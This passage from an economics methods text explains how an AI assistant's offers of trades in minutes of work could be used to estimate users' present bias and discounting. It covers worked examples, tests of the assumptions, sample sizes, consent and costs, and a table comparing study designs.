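Suppose a user called Kate will do at most 20 minutes of dull work today for a benefit that arrives next week, such as a sorted photo archive. Today she gives that benefit a weight of 0.63, so it will be worth 20/0.63 = 31.7 minutes of work to her when it arrives. An analyst who assumed a weight of 0.95 would get 21.1 minutes.

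The error would matter if the assistant could get Kate the same archive for 25 minutes of her time, spent on the day it arrives. The trade is good for her if the archive is worth 31.7 minutes to her, but not if it is worth 21.1.

This step assumes that Kate discounts the archive the same way she discounts work. The analyst can check this by asking her a week ahead for the most work she would do on the first Friday to receive an archive on the second. If β and δ carry over, her limit should rise from 20 minutes to 0.90 × 31.7 = 28.6 minutes. If it stays near 20, the estimates from work don't apply to photo archives.

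The estimates are also averages, and Kate's β may differ from them. With a β of 0.5, the archive would be worth 44 minutes to her, and with a β of 0.9 it would be worth 25. Differences of that size are plausible. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013), the working paper version of the effort experiment described earlier, reports a standard deviation of 0.20 in individual participants' estimated β, although some of that spread is estimation error.

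The ratios of 0.63 and 0.90 are illustrative, and a real study might find much less discounting. Augenblick and colleagues, whose 80 participants decided both a week ahead and on the day, estimated a β of 0.888 and found no measurable ordinary discounting from one week to the next. With those estimates, Kate's archive would be worth 22.5 minutes, and assuming 0.95 would do little harm.

### Assumptions and how to test them

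The design makes four main assumptions: that a minute of work is equally unpleasant on both dates, that the amounts are small, that users trust the assistant to do what it said, and that choices are equally random in both groups. The table shows what the analyst would estimate if an assumption failed and the true values were β = 0.70 and δ = 0.90.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Estimated β | Estimated δ |
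|---|---|---|---|
| Equal unpleasantness | The first Friday is busy, so each minute is 1.2 times as unpleasant | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Equal unpleasantness | Users expect future minutes to be 20 percent less unpleasant than they turn out to be | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Small amounts | Each extra minute is more unpleasant than the last | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Trust | Users see a 20 percent chance that future work will never come due | 0.56 | 0.90 |
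| Stable choice noise | Advance decisions are half as random | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A busy Friday distorts the estimate of δ but not β, because it lowers both ratios in the same proportion. The second estimate of βδ can reveal the problem, since the same-day ratio falls to 0.53 while the comparison of responses to c still gives 0.63. Starting different users in different weeks would average out busy dates.

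A difference in choice noise has the opposite pattern. If advance decisions are half as random, both of that group's responses double and their ratio stays the same, but the second estimate rises to 1.26. Such a difference is likely, since only users deciding on the day know what mood they are in that day. The ratios within each group should therefore be the main estimates. If the second estimate still disagrees with them after the analyst spreads out the start dates, the noise probably differs between the groups.

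Optimism is harder to detect. Someone with no present bias who expects next week's minutes to be only 70 percent as unpleasant as today's would produce the same ratios and the same second estimate as a present-biased person with β = 0.70. This is a realistic worry because Breig, Gibson and Shrader ran experiments that led them to reject the view that present bias alone explains why people abandon their plans, and their results are consistent with optimism.

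Their method suggests a test that gives people information about their own past choices. After a first round, the groups could swap, and the assistant could show a random half of users how their answers in advance had differed from their answers on the day. Optimistic users should then revise what they expect. Users who are only present-biased would learn nothing about the work, so they should answer as before, unless they now try to look consistent.

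How unpleasant the work seems can also depend on when people are asked. In Augenblick and Rabin (2019), *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, people agreed to 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks if they had just been working. Both groups should therefore answer after the same short stretch of required work, as participants did in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues.

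That experiment also suggests that 20 or 30 minutes may be too long to treat every minute as equally unpleasant. For one of the two jobs, the estimated unpleasantness rose with the number of tasks to the power of 1.59, so 50 tasks on one day were about as unpleasant as 32 on each of two days. Each task took a little under a minute. If the same exponent applied to minutes, a user with a βδ of 0.63 would be indifferent between 20 minutes of work today and 26.7 next week. An analyst who treated all minutes as equal would estimate βδ as 20/26.7 = 0.75.

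To test whether every minute of work is equally unpleasant, the assistant could require some work from everyone on both dates and vary the required amount at random. If it is, 5 extra required minutes will not affect whether users accept an offer. If the extra minutes do affect it, the analyst can estimate how the unpleasantness of each minute changes with the amount of work, or make smaller offers.

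A user who doubts that the b minutes will come due looks present-biased, so the assistant needs a record of doing what it said it would. The analyst can ask users how likely they think the work is to come due, and compare early rounds with later ones. A payment that depends on finishing everything also helps. Augenblick and colleagues paid $100 in the seventh week to participants who completed all the work, and $10 to those who didn't.

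Many experiments ask for several decisions and carry out only one, picked at random. Reddinger tested whether this matters by having online workers divide 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays. The estimate of β was 0.895 when each decision had a 10 percent chance of being carried out and 0.281 when the decision was certain to be carried out. In Reddinger (2024), an earlier version of *Temptation*, the estimates were 1.009 and 0.581. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both versions present bias was much stronger when the decision was certain to be carried out. An assistant usually has to interpret choices that take effect, so the choices it offers should take effect too.

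A further check is to let users choose, at no cost, whether the assistant should follow their advance answers or their same-day answers. When Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a similar choice, 59 percent favored the advance answers. Earlier in the study, when choosing on the day of the work, those participants had moved an average of 3.6 tasks to the later date, compared with 0.9 for the others. Optimism alone would give people no reason to limit their later choices, so this is good evidence of some present bias, although almost nobody would pay even 25 cents to limit them.

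### How many people the study needs

The arithmetic is easiest in a design with two groups. Everyone faces the same immediate reward, but accepting leads to a better future for one group, by an amount the analyst knows. As in the tax credit example, δ (or βδ, if users are present-biased) is the difference between the groups' log odds of accepting, divided by the difference in future value.

Suppose n people in each group make one decision each. The variance of a group's measured log odds is 1/[np(1 − p)], where p is the share who accept. Near 50 percent acceptance, this is 4/n. The variance of the difference between the groups is twice as large, so

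standard error of δ = √(8/n) / shift in future value

| Shift in future value | People per group for a standard error of 0.05 | For a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,800 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 5,000 |

Doubling the shift cuts the number of people needed to a quarter, as long as acceptance stays near 50 percent. If a minute of work has a reward of −0.1, as in the example, avoiding 5 more minutes is a shift of 0.5 and avoiding 10 more is a shift of 1. Large shifts move acceptance away from 50 percent, which reduces the gain. With δ = 0.9 and a shift of 2, acceptance might be 29 percent in one group and 71 percent in the other, and the study would need about 970 people per group instead of the 800 it would need at 50 percent. Large shifts also make it less plausible that every minute is equally unpleasant.

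An estimate with a standard error of 0.05 is not very precise. If the estimate of δ is 0.90, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.00, and a δ of 1.00 means no discounting. A larger sample doesn't correct a mistake about the shift. If the true shift is 1 and the analyst believes it is 1.1, the estimate will settle at 0.82.

The full design needs more data because the analyst must estimate four responses, and the advance group responds less strongly to both amounts. If b and c each have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 9,000 decisions per group would give standard errors of about 0.05 for both β and δ. With 20 offers per user, that is 450 users per group. The more similar each user's answers are to one another, the more users the study would need.

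Letting users divide the work would be much more efficient. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β with a standard error of 0.033 from only 1,600 decisions. Their participants used a slider to divide up to 50 tasks between the dates, and each division reveals more than a yes or no to a single offer.

### Consent and the cost to users

A user who accepts an offer does c minutes of work, and one who refuses does b minutes a week later. If the assistant carries out all 18,000 offers, at about 25 minutes each, users will spend 7,500 hours working. Reddinger paid $9.50 to people who finished the experiment, and the typical participant did 36 minutes of tasks. At that rate, the work would cost about $120,000. Carrying out one offer in ten would reduce this to $12,000, but the results might then understate present bias.

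Developers could save money by using chores that users have to do anyway, such as checking receipts. But chores have their own deadlines and consequences, which would affect the answers. If the assistant could do the chore itself, it would also be withholding help for the sake of the study. Users should know this before they agree to take part, and developers should pay them for their time.

They should also know how much work they could face in total, that the assistant picks the amounts at random, and that refusing to join won't affect the service. Because each user is in only one group during the first round, the developer can explain all this without revealing which answers it will compare, and then explain the comparison afterward.

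Participants must be free to leave, but someone who plans to quit before the second Friday has no reason to work now to avoid work then, and so looks impatient. Paying for all completed work leaves people free to quit, while a bonus for finishing gives them a reason to stay. The analyst should still report how many people left each group.

The users who agree to take part and stay to the end may be unusual. Of 389 people who took Reddinger's comprehension quiz, 220 answered every question correctly and gave consent, and 180 finished. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that their participants were relatively patient, since they were willing to work and wait seven weeks for $100. Estimates from volunteers may therefore understate how much other users discount.

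Consent should cover the use of the estimates as well as the work. A company selling subscriptions could use a user's β to predict when they are likely to accept an offer they would have refused a week earlier. An assistant with permission to measure a user's present bias would still need separate permission to overrule their choices on the day.

A developer may prefer data that can be collected without burdening users. The table compares the main options. Where it lists rewards inferred from observed choices, the analyst must also know or assume the reward of the reference action.

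| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What the data identify | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choices in one setting | Nothing useful | Everything | Neither δ nor the rewards | Every δ fits |
| Exclusion restriction | Future prospects | Immediate reward | A short list of values of δ, with rewards for each | The factor also changes the immediate reward |
| Equal current values | Future prospects | Value of acting now and taking the reference action next | One δ and the rewards | The assumption is hard to judge |
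| Known last period | Time remaining | Immediate reward | One or several values of δ | Rewards change near the end |
| Limits on the reward's shape | Size or type of action | Assumed shape | A range of δ, or a few values | A wrong shape gives a believable δ |
| Second setting with δ known | Consequences of actions | Rewards | Rewards, up to a constant | Rewards differ between settings |
| Two exclusion restrictions, with present bias | Future prospects in two comparisons | Immediate rewards | βδ precisely, β and δ poorly | β and δ have nearly the same effect |
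| Money sooner or later | Dates and amounts | Kind of reward | A discount rate for money | Answers reflect borrowing and saving |
| Timing of a single task | Days until the deadline | Assumed spread of unpleasantness | Neither β nor δ without that assumption | A wrong spread looks like present bias |
| Effort trades, on the day and in advance | Minutes of work and date of decision | Kind of work and work dates | β, δ and values in minutes of work | Optimism or distrust looks like present bias |
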